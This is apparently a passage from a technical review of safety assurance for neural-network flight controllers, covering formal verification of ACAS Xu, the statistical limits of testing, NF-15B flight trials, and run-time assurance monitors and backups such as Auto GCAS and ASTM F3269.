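*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the same family of 45 networks in this way. It defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, then works backwards from every such collision to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead to it.

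1. They rounded positions to the nearest 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. Every state that rounds to the same values produces the same advisory, so one run of the network covers all of them. The method never has to examine the weights.
2. They divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups, by position, heading, the two speeds, the previous advisory and whether the vertical gap was closing.
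3. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under a given advisory. They kept only the states in which the network would really have issued that advisory.
4. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remained, the group was unreachable. If the trail led back to two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, they had found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.
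5. They replayed that encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collided, they used finer rounding and tried again.

Bak and Tran found encounters that also ended in collisions on the original networks, usually in less than a minute. In one, the intruder approaches a slow ownship from behind. The ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back. In another, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and the value of the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. They consider this jump a likely cause.

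Random simulation would have struggled to find many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters with the vertical gap closing, and only about seven ended in a collision.

They did prove safety for one set of conditions, an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof used finer rounding, covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner normally cruises. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision.

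These results show that the properties listed in 2017 were not a sufficient safety case. Reluplex had proved that these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, but collisions were still possible. The results are about early prototypes and don't show that any system in service is unsafe.

### Working forwards from first detection

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Claviere, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) attempts to prove the requirement for the system as a whole, without first writing a complete specification for the network. The researchers were from Collins Aerospace, the engineering school ISAE-SUPAERO and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Aviation standards expect engineers to break the system's requirements down into a complete specification for each component, but training examples specify a network's behaviour only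 at individual points.

They divided the situations in which the ownship first detects an intruder into 198,764 boxes. For each box, they calculated a region guaranteed to contain every position the aircraft could reach before the next advisory. A solver then found which advisories the network might issue anywhere in that region, and they calculated what could happen after each one. To limit the number of regions, they merged those that were close together. If a region touched the collision zone, they split the box it started from and repeated the analysis on the smaller boxes.

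The safety proof covers 90.3% of the starting conditions. Those with the intruder approaching from the left were the most difficult. The remaining 9.7% may be safe, because the calculated regions are larger than the real ones and can touch the collision zone when no real flight path does. They may also include genuine collisions of the kind that Bak and Tran later found. Because 90.3% is not a probability of safety, engineers can't compare it with a target such as one failure in a billion flight hours. The result is most useful for showing them where they still need other evidence or a design change.

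Researchers have obtained complete results for simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports closed-loop proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified research systems. Bak and Tran note that one analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 hours of processor time, even with the speed of each aircraft fixed. For spacecraft, ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) describes a project that represents all the trajectories from a region of starting points as polynomials and calculates how large the error in those polynomials could be. This gives a guaranteed bound on quantities such as the closest approach between two spacecraft.

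### What a proof leaves open

A solver can't check whether engineers chose the right property. When 35 networks violated the second property in the Reluplex study, Katz and colleagues decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" could score worst even with the intruder far away. The failed proof prompted people to re-examine the requirement, but a successful proof of a property that is too weak would not.

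Closed-loop proofs also depend on the model of the aircraft. Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the sensors are perfect and that the ownship follows every advisory immediately. The collisions they found are more convincing because the system failed even in these ideal conditions, but the same assumptions weaken their proof of safety for fast aircraft. That proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would get 2,400 feet closer between checks, more than twice the width of the collision zone. Claviere and colleagues avoided this gap by covering the motion between advisories, although they too assumed that the intruder flies straight.

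The network in the aircraft may differ from the one in the proof. Many solvers reason about exact numbers, while computers round the result of each calculation, and different hardware or software can round differently. Ladner and colleagues had to specify the exact software version used to check counterexamples, because those close to a limit could otherwise change from valid to invalid. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and did not guarantee that its answers were free of rounding errors. Engineers can allow for such differences with a margin. If the limit is 1.5, they might prove that the output stays below 1.4 and show separately that the installed network's output never differs from the analysed network's by more than 0.1. If they compress the network to fit the flight computer, they need to repeat the proof or show that the change stays within the margin. Bak and Tran's proof of safety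 applies only to the version with their rounding, so the installed system must include the same rounding.

For networks that take camera images, it is hard to define formally which inputs a proof should cover. ACAS Xu has inputs such as distance and speed, so "the intruder is directly ahead" translates into a few inequalities, but nobody can write inequalities that pick out every image containing a runway. Vidot and colleagues note that no text or model can describe how a runway looks in all conditions of weather, light and sensor error, so developers use large collections of images instead.

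Engineers can still prove properties that hold for images close to a particular one, for example that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than one brightness level out of 255. Such a proof is useful against sensor noise, but fog or a wet runway changes an image far more.

The developers of the competition's taxiing network instead attached a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position and heading, along with two numbers representing variations in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and solvers could answer every question about it. But the proofs cover only images the generator can produce. They don't apply to a taxiway with glare or worn markings if the generator never produces one.

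## Testing, simulation and flight experience

Flight trials run the actual controller in real weather with real sensors, so they can expose mistakes in the aircraft model that a proof relies on. But catastrophic failures have to be so rare that a practical number of trials would probably include none, even if the system missed its target.

### How many hours without a failure

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Engineers usually want 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit. This means that if the rate were above the limit, a test with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. So

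e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05, which gives t ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A hundred aircraft could complete the test for a major failure condition (10⁻⁵ per flight hour) in four months, but the test for a catastrophic one would take them 3,400 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the total flight time needed rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ, where λ is the target failure rate.

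The same rule works for a probability per use. Pai's warning system for no-entry signs is allowed to miss 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations. An airline could support the claim that the system meets this limit by collecting 3 / 0.0002 = 15,000 operations without a miss.

### The arguments of 1993

Two 1993 papers argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of the most critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for shortcuts and found none that worked.

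Running tests faster than real time can shorten testing if the system is idle most of the time. If it receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing could cover enough inputs. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second and tends to use most of its computer's capacity, which leaves little room to speed up its tests. For a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, Butler and Finelli estimate that the expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years.

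A program's failure rate falls as testers remove errors, so engineers might also fit a curve to the falling rates and extend it to predict when the program will reach its target rate. Butler and Finelli extended such curves for six experimental programs and estimated that just finding the last error that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

A third possibility is to have separate teams write three programs and let the aircraft follow the majority output. If each program fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But independence also needs evidence. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure, so the testers might assume independence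 and estimate a system failure rate several hundred times lower than the true one. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 separately written programs on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that separately developed versions of a program can fail together because some inputs are hard for every version. Neural networks are likely to have the same problem, since two networks trained on similar images may both fail in the same glare.

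Their main argument concerns what an observer can conclude from a clean test. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system will survive another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail in the next 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing. A stronger conclusion requires a strong prior belief from some other source. Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources and found them all too weak. For example, if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, the same kind of calculation gives it only an 11/12 chance of succeeding next time.

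They did not think the target itself was unreasonable. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Software might meet the target, but in their view nobody would know until it had been in service for a very long time.

### Replies to the 1993 papers

Later writers mostly accept the arithmetic but disagree about its implications. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that prior testing cannot show a low enough failure rate for avionics.

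Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, which weakened the purely statistical objection. But after billions of simulated hours, the main doubts are whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks each output as right or wrong is correct.

Littlewood and Strigini also objected to two uses of their paper. Some people cited it for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but the paper set none, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Others used it to defend DO-178B, arguing that an authority should not ask for a demonstration that nobody can give. They replied that if there are only limited grounds for confidence in a flight control system, it is useful for an analysis to show this.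 That seems right, although an authority still has to decide whether to approve the system.

One option is to require less reliability from the software. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines that never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands, so any further reduction in risk had to come from other protection. Another option is to introduce a system gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal for road vehicles in which each period of safe operation supports a prediction about a limited period ahead. Early deployment is kept small to limit the risk, but the first users still accept a risk that has not yet been shown to be low.

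### Starting from a defensible belief

Before engineers test a system, they have usually analysed its design and perhaps proved some of its properties. An ordinary Bayesian analysis can combine this knowledge with test results, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could justify so much detail, and when a test produces no failures, the details they invent can determine the answer.

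Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only beliefs that the assessor can defend. Many complete sets of probabilities fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Their assessor believes with probability θ that the fatality rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε, and wants to show that the rate is at most p, a less demanding limit.

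After a test without fatalities, the worst case puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate only just above p. These are the highest rate that the favourable belief allows and the unacceptable rate that is hardest to detect. After n miles without a fatality, the confidence that the rate is at most p is approximately

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Both exponentials shrink as the miles accumulate, but the one for the unacceptable rate shrinks faster, so confidence rises.

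In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, the 3/λ rule requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative method requires only 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if the assessor starts out 10% confident.

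The formula gives a less encouraging result for aircraft. An assessor who is 90% confident that a controller's catastrophic failure rate is at most 10⁻¹¹ per hour, and who wants 95% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁹, would still need about 755 million hours, or 86,000 years, of testing. An assessor who started out 95% confident of the lower rate would need none. At such low failure rates, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the initial belief, much as Littlewood and Strigini had warned.

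The method also requires far more miles after a failure. With 90% initial confidence, about 186 million fatality-free miles would support a limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles. After a single fatality, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.88 billion miles. The initial belief is only that the rate is at or below the goal, so the worst case now puts the rate as low as possible, at one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles. A fatality would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

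Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, suggest how formal verification could supply the initial belief. Suppose a solver proves that a network's answer stays the same throughout a small region around each of many test inputs, and these regions contain 99.99% of the inputs expected in service. If the network answers every test input correctly, and the same answer is right for the rest of that input's region, the network is wrong on at most 0.01% of inputs. The value of θ is then the assessor's confidence in the solver and in these assumptions.

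This could work for a network with a few numerical inputs, but the regions that solvers can handle around camera images are usually far too small. The framework also requires a frozen network, independent demands and unchanged operating conditions. The paper that proposes it describes the choice of θ as an open problem and presents the framework as a supplement to other safety arguments.

### A statistical certificate for black-box systems

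Levy and Perl propose a sampling-based certificate that doesn't require access to the network's weights. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. A developer then tests whether the system meets that standard.

1. The developer draws images from the expected operating conditions and keeps those that the network classifies correctly.
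2. For each image, a tool called RoMA makes many randomly disturbed copies and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. RoMA tests whether these confidence scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and applies a mathematical transformation if they do not.
4. It uses the fitted curve to estimate how often a disturbance would make the network give a wrong answer.
5. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is within the limit.

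Levy and Perl report that, on small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes. This result supports using RoMA to compare networks or find weak spots, but it doesn't show that RoMA can verify a probability of one in a billion.

They use that figure as the target in a case study of an automatic braking system but report no measured failure rate. They say that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from the true value. For a margin of m at 99% confidence, it requires

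n = ln(100) / (2m²)

The margin m cannot exceed the target of 10⁻⁹, so n is at least about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years, not counting the disturbed copies of each image. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this inequality is very conservative. A simple count of failures would need about 4.6 billion independent images without an error.

Fitting a curve to the scores reduces the number of disturbed copies needed, but a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the centre of a normal distribution. The curve can fit a few thousand scores well near the centre even though they provide almost no information about the distribution's shape that far out.

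The certificate also leaves out errors on undisturbed images, because the procedure keeps only images that the network classifies correctly. A network that missed one pedestrian in twenty could still score well on the rest. Levy and Perl accept that the certified rate no longer applies if conditions in service differ from those the images represent.

### NASA's flights with a modified F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project used neural networks to control a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The first version was trained before flight, and a later one adapted in the air. According to Skytrailer, a private aviation site, the pre-trained network flew in spring 1999, in tests of only the parts that did not learn. FlightGlobal reported 15 flights in four weeks and said the software relearned to fly the aircraft six times a second, which conflicts with Skytrailer's account. NASA said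 that the system worked extremely well but overshot slightly in pitch, and some pilots called it "a bit sloppy".

Even if all 15 flights were failure-free, they would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure per flight was below about 18%. Research flights are much more useful for learning how pilots and a controller work together, as later flights showed.

In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the second-generation system, which learned during flights in 2006. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. When the difference between the aircraft's actual and desired response exceeded a threshold, the software, which had no information about what had failed, adjusted the networks' weights up to 80 times a second until the difference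 shrank.

The team simulated two kinds of failure. In one, the flight computer changed how the canards (small surfaces ahead of the wing) responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow, which made the aircraft less stable. In the other, it locked the left stabilator, one half of the moving tailplane. Pulling the stick then produced only half the expected pitching force and rolled the aircraft.

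Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report how two pilots rated the aircraft in formation flight with the stabilator locked. On the Cooper-Harper scale, 1 is best and 10 is worst, and ratings below 4 are in the top category. Each cell in the table gives the ratings for moving into position and for holding it.

| Condition, without adaptation | Pilot A | Pilot B |
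|---|---|---|
| No failure | 2 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Stabilator locked at its normal position | 6 and 5 at first, 3 and 3 on a later date | 4 and 4 |
| Stabilator locked 4 degrees from its normal position | 3 and 3 | 4 and 3 |

The failure made the aircraft less difficult to fly than the researchers had expected, because the pilots learned to compensate. Without realising it, they began moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This left less room for the networks to improve the handling.

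The ratings showed no consistent improvement with adaptation switched on. Pitch control generally got better, but the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections keep an oscillation going instead of stopping it. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that, in the earlier flights, adaptation showed potential when damage made the aircraft unstable but gave little or no benefit when a control surface failed.

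The pilot and the networks were adapting to the same failure at the same time. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note that diagonal stick movements linked the aircraft's pitch and roll responses, which could affect how the networks adjusted their weights. A simulation with a fixed model of the pilot could miss this interaction. The flights exposed the oscillation, but two pilots are too few to show how common it would be.

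The team limited the size of the weights and of the networks' commands, and allowed only manoeuvres with predicted structural loads within 70% of the design limit. It also kept the aircraft below the speed of sound, after design difficulties and a shortage of resources ended plans for supersonic tests. In the flights that Bomben and colleagues describe, the networks adapted to failures at only one of the two planned test conditions, 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. These limits made the trials acceptable, but the results provide little evidence about learning in other parts of the flight envelope.

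### Simulators and rare conditions

Simulators can supply far more hours than test aircraft, but their inaccuracies can affect both the design and the evidence for it. The F-15 team used a simulator to set the thresholds at which the networks began to learn, 20% above the errors seen in moderately aggressive manoeuvres. If the simulated errors had been too small, the networks might have adapted to ordinary flying. The team also had to adjust the limits in its structural load model after comparing the model with flight measurements.

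Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 1993 that an assessor can handle doubt about an assumption by treating the system as certain to fail if the assumption is false. Suppose simulated tests support a failure probability of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator misses a condition that would make the controller fail. By this conservative reasoning, the overall failure probability could be as high as about 1%, and running the simulator for longer would not reduce it.

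Random testing can easily miss rare conditions. If a runway-detection network always fails when a low sun reflects off a wet runway, and this happens on one approach in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 randomly chosen approaches will not include it. Testers can deliberately include more difficult cases, but to estimate the overall failure rate, they then have to weight each result by how often that condition occurs in service:

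overall failure rate = sum(wᵢ pᵢ)

A network's overall failure rate is Σ wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of operations in condition i and pᵢ is the failure rate in that condition. If a network fails on one foggy approach in 1,000 and never in clear air, its overall rate is 1 in 100,000 where 1% of approaches are foggy. At an airport where 20% are foggy, the same network's rate is twenty times as high.

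Trial records also need to show what kinds of errors occurred. Salako and Muhammad consider a system that decides when a self-driving car needs to intervene. Its log might record four errors in 50,000 decisions, but not whether they were false alarms or missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that claims based on such records can be dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to use the records cautiously. Interventions also make results harder to interpret, because if a safety pilot takes over and the aircraft lands safely, investigators still have to work out what would have happened without the takeover.

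### Reused tests and retrained networks

Test results also become less reliable if developers use them to choose between networks. A network that is wrong on one image in 1,000 has a 5% chance of classifying 3,000 test images without an error. If developers train 20 networks with this error rate, and their errors fall on different images, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. Reporting only that network's result would make it look much better than it is. Developers can avoid this by keeping a set of images that they use only once, after choosing the final network.

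If a network fails a test and developers retrain it on the images it got wrong, repeating the test shows mainly that it has learned those images. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix to conventional software can introduce a new error, and the only way they could see to gain confidence in the fix was to run the new version for a long time without failure. The same applies to a retrained network, because its response to any input may have changed.

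Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much earlier experience counts after an update, using the example of a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs no further miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor was 90% confident that the first version met its ambitious goal, but has only the comparison with that version as a basis for confidence in the second.

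The weights in the F-15's neural networks could change from one second to the next, so hours flown with one set of weights did not test the next set. Trials of a controller that adapts in flight therefore have to cover the learning process itself, including the failures that trigger it and the pilot's reactions to it.

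## Run-time monitors, input filters and backup controllers

For most learned controllers, neither tests nor proofs can show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion hours. With run-time assurance, the controller doesn't have to be that reliable. The controller operates the aircraft while a monitor checks whether the aircraft could still recover from a mistake, and a conventional backup takes over before recovery becomes impossible. If the monitor and backup always work, the aircraft stays safe whatever the network does, so the safety argument depends on these simpler components instead. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

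The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against human error. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce a tutorial on protecting autonomous controllers in the same way.

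### Checking whether the airplane can still stop

Suppose a network drives a taxiing airplane towards a line it must not cross. The brakes can reduce the speed by 2 metres per second every second, so stopping from v metres per second takes v²/4 metres. At 10 metres per second, that is 25 metres. If the airplane is moving at that speed 20 metres from the line, it hasn't crossed yet, but it certainly will. The monitor therefore has to check whether the airplane can still stop. Once a second, the system goes through these steps:

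1. The network proposes a command. At 10 metres per second and 40 metres from the line, it might propose gaining 1 metre per second over the next second.
2. The monitor predicts the result. The airplane would be 29.5 metres from the line, moving at 11 metres per second.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup would still work from there. Stopping would take 30.25 metres, so it wouldn't.
4. The switch rejects the command and selects the backup, which brakes fully.

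If the network had proposed a constant speed, the airplane would have had 30 metres left and needed 25, so the switch would have passed the command through.

The safety argument is short. The airplane starts in a state from which it can stop in time. The monitor accepts a command only if it leads to another such state, and full braking also keeps the airplane in such states. It can therefore always stop in time, and developers can retrain the network without repeating this proof. They do have to establish the following:

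- **Inputs.** The monitor receives correct data or detects that the data are wrong. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a navigation failure must not cause Auto GCAS to roll upside down and pull into the ground.
- **Monitor.** Whenever it accepts a command, the backup can still keep the aircraft safe, even with the largest expected delays and prediction errors.
- **Switch.** It passes on exactly one command at a time, acts quickly enough, and doesn't destabilise the aircraft by alternating between controllers.
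- **Backup.** It is available when needed and works from every state in which the switch might select it.
- **Independence.** Nothing that makes the network fail also disables the monitor, switch or backup.

In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, published by NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) recommend most of these requirements and add that the protection must not create hazards of its own.

The proof depends on an accurate model of the airplane. If a wet surface reduces braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, stopping from 10 metres per second takes about 33 metres. An airplane that the monitor allowed to get within 30 metres of the line at that speed would cross it.

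When a system is too complicated for engineers to calculate all the recoverable states in advance, the monitor can instead simulate the backup's escape manoeuvre in flight before accepting each command. Hobbs and colleagues note that the backup can then be an unverified program, even another neural network. If its latest escape path fails the check, the aircraft follows the last path that passed. The simulation still has to be accurate, and each path has to end somewhere safe, such as a circle the airplane can keep flying.

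### From safety bags to ASTM F3269

An older design, the safety bag, is a separate computer with its own specification. It checks whether the main computer's actions are safe, not whether they are the best ones. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes similar patterns from the 1996 edition of ARP4754. In one, a monitor disconnects a function whose output is wrong, which is enough if the aircraft can do without that function. In another, a backup replaces a function that has failed. A learned flight controller would usually need both a monitor and a backup. The simplex architecture, proposed in 1998, pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, trusted one.

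The standards organisation ASTM International turned this idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who were in the working group, explain the revision in *ASTM F3269*. The revision adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor and backup use them. If the learned controller's job calls for level A, every protective component must meet level A.

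The standard also requires a monitor that can detect the learned controller's misbehaviour, and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe, at every point where the controller may operate. Developers must fill any gap in this coverage or forbid operation there. In a German cargo drone project, for example, the backup ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it doesn't fly over people.

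Engineers disagree about how much assurance the learned controller itself still needs. According to Brat and Pai, ASTM promotes the architecture for functions that have not gone through traditional development assurance, but warns in its standard against using it to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai's own recommendations do not reduce the assurance required of the learned function. Fenn and colleagues conclude that, under current aviation practice, a learned function inside level A protection would need at least level C assurance. The monitor would also have to detect all of the function's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and none of those failures could disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues doubt that developers can meet the first two of these requirements.

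If engineers assume nothing about the network, the protection has to meet the whole safety target alone, so it helps to keep some requirements on the network. Suppose the network puts the aircraft in danger once in 1,000 hours, and the target is one catastrophe in a billion hours. The protection may then fail at most once in a million dangerous situations. By the 3/λ rule for testing, 3,000 hours without a dangerous situation would support the first claim, and 3 million successful rescues, mostly simulated, would support the second. This is far more practical than 3 billion flight hours, provided the simulated dangers are as difficult as those the network causes.

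### Altering a command as little as possible

A switch can make an aircraft brake or turn abruptly. Active set invariance filtering avoids this by adjusting the learned controller's command before the situation becomes urgent. Engineers define a safety margin h that is positive when the aircraft can recover and zero at the limit. At every moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose the command u closest to the proposed command, such that dh/dt ≥ −γh

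Here dh/dt is how fast the margin would change under command u, and γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. This is a common form of the condition, but Hobbs and colleagues write it more generally as a set of linear limits on the command. They also require that the aircraft can always carry out at least one command that satisfies every limit.

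For the taxiing airplane, h can be 4d − v², where d is the distance to the line and v is the speed. With γ = 0.2 per second and a speed of 10 metres per second, the filter changes a proposal to hold speed as follows.

| Distance to the line | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Command after filtering (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 300 | 1 | 0 |
| 75 m | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 100 | −1 | −1 |
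| 25 m | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The condition the engineers chose determines what counts as "as little as possible". At 50 metres, the filter is already braking, although the airplane could safely hold its speed for another two seconds. A larger γ would delay the braking and make it harsher.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined how a network with such a filter could meet MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. In the two sections they analysed, they found two criteria that the handbook's usual methods could not easily verify for a complex network. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software eliminates hazardous events. The filter satisfies this criterion only in part, because it helps only with hazards that its limits prevent. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the functions of the integrated system, and they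 saw no limitation in using the filter to meet it.

They wrote an assurance case for both criteria in Goal Structuring Notation, arguing that every command passes through the filter, that the filter releases only safe commands and runs fast enough, and that the engineers derived its limits correctly. They count 51 pieces of evidence to collect, although their breakdown adds up to 55. The largest category is mathematical analysis, with 11 items, and many others concern models and simulations. The case is for an abstract design, so someone applying it to a real aircraft would still have to produce the evidence. They ran out of time to analyse other relevant sections of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour.

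### When there is no safe fallback

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, notes that EASA does not recognise the 2017 edition of F3269 as an acceptable means of compliance. One of the study's objections is that a safe fallback may be the hardest part to design. For example, a taxiing airplane can brake to a stop, but stopping on a runway may be dangerous if another airplane is about to land.

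Landing is even harder. An airplane can usually abandon an approach and climb away, but late in the landing roll it may have too little runway left to take off again. A monitor also has to distinguish a normal landing from an imminent crash, which can require knowing exactly where the runway is. If the learned controller's job is to find the runway, the monitor needs a second way to find it. Auto GCAS avoids the problem because it is required not to activate during landings.

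F3269's coverage rule forbids the learned controller to operate in such gaps. Another option is to rely on the pilot. In an FAA specialist's example for the standard, a conventional backup protects a learning autopilot, and the pilot can disconnect both. That gives a small airplane two layers of protection, but relying on the pilot doesn't help an aircraft without one, or one whose pilot has only a second or two to react.

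Cima and colleagues also argue that recognising danger can be as complex as the task being monitored, in which case they would put the effort into making the main system more reliable. They add that even a perfect monitor only detects failures and cannot make the learned function do its job. These objections apply much more strongly to perception than to control. Auto GCAS needs a terrain map, the aircraft's state and a prediction of one manoeuvre, so its task is far simpler than flying a fighter. No comparably simple check exists for a system that finds other aircraft in camera images.

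### False alarms

An unnecessary takeover interrupts the flight and may be dangerous. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false pull-up.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and recover at the limit of their comfort, to find out when a takeover would feel premature. The designers then classed a takeover as a nuisance if it happened more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the jet could still clear the ground. The F-16 always uses the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull, which pilots already know from training. Test pilots trusted the system more because they knew it was 98% reliable. That reliability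 is valuable in a last resort for a competent pilot but would be far too low for a network that often needed rescuing.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Test results for a network apply only to inputs like those tested, so developers often add a filter that rejects unfamiliar inputs. The simplest filters check quantities such as altitude, or the brightness and contrast of an image. A more elaborate filter uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

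None of these methods gives a definite answer. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, which a filter has to summarise. Cima and colleagues explain that an unusual summary is evidence of an unusual image, but an ordinary summary doesn't prove that the image is ordinary. Adjusting the image before the filter checks it can also hide a problem. If software brightens a very dark image to the normal level, the image will pass a brightness check even though the runway markings may be lost in the dark areas.

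When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false. Suppose one approach in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly rejecting 1% of ordinary approaches. In a million approaches, it would catch 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and reject about 10,000 ordinary ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. A less sensitive filter would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the unfamiliar approaches.

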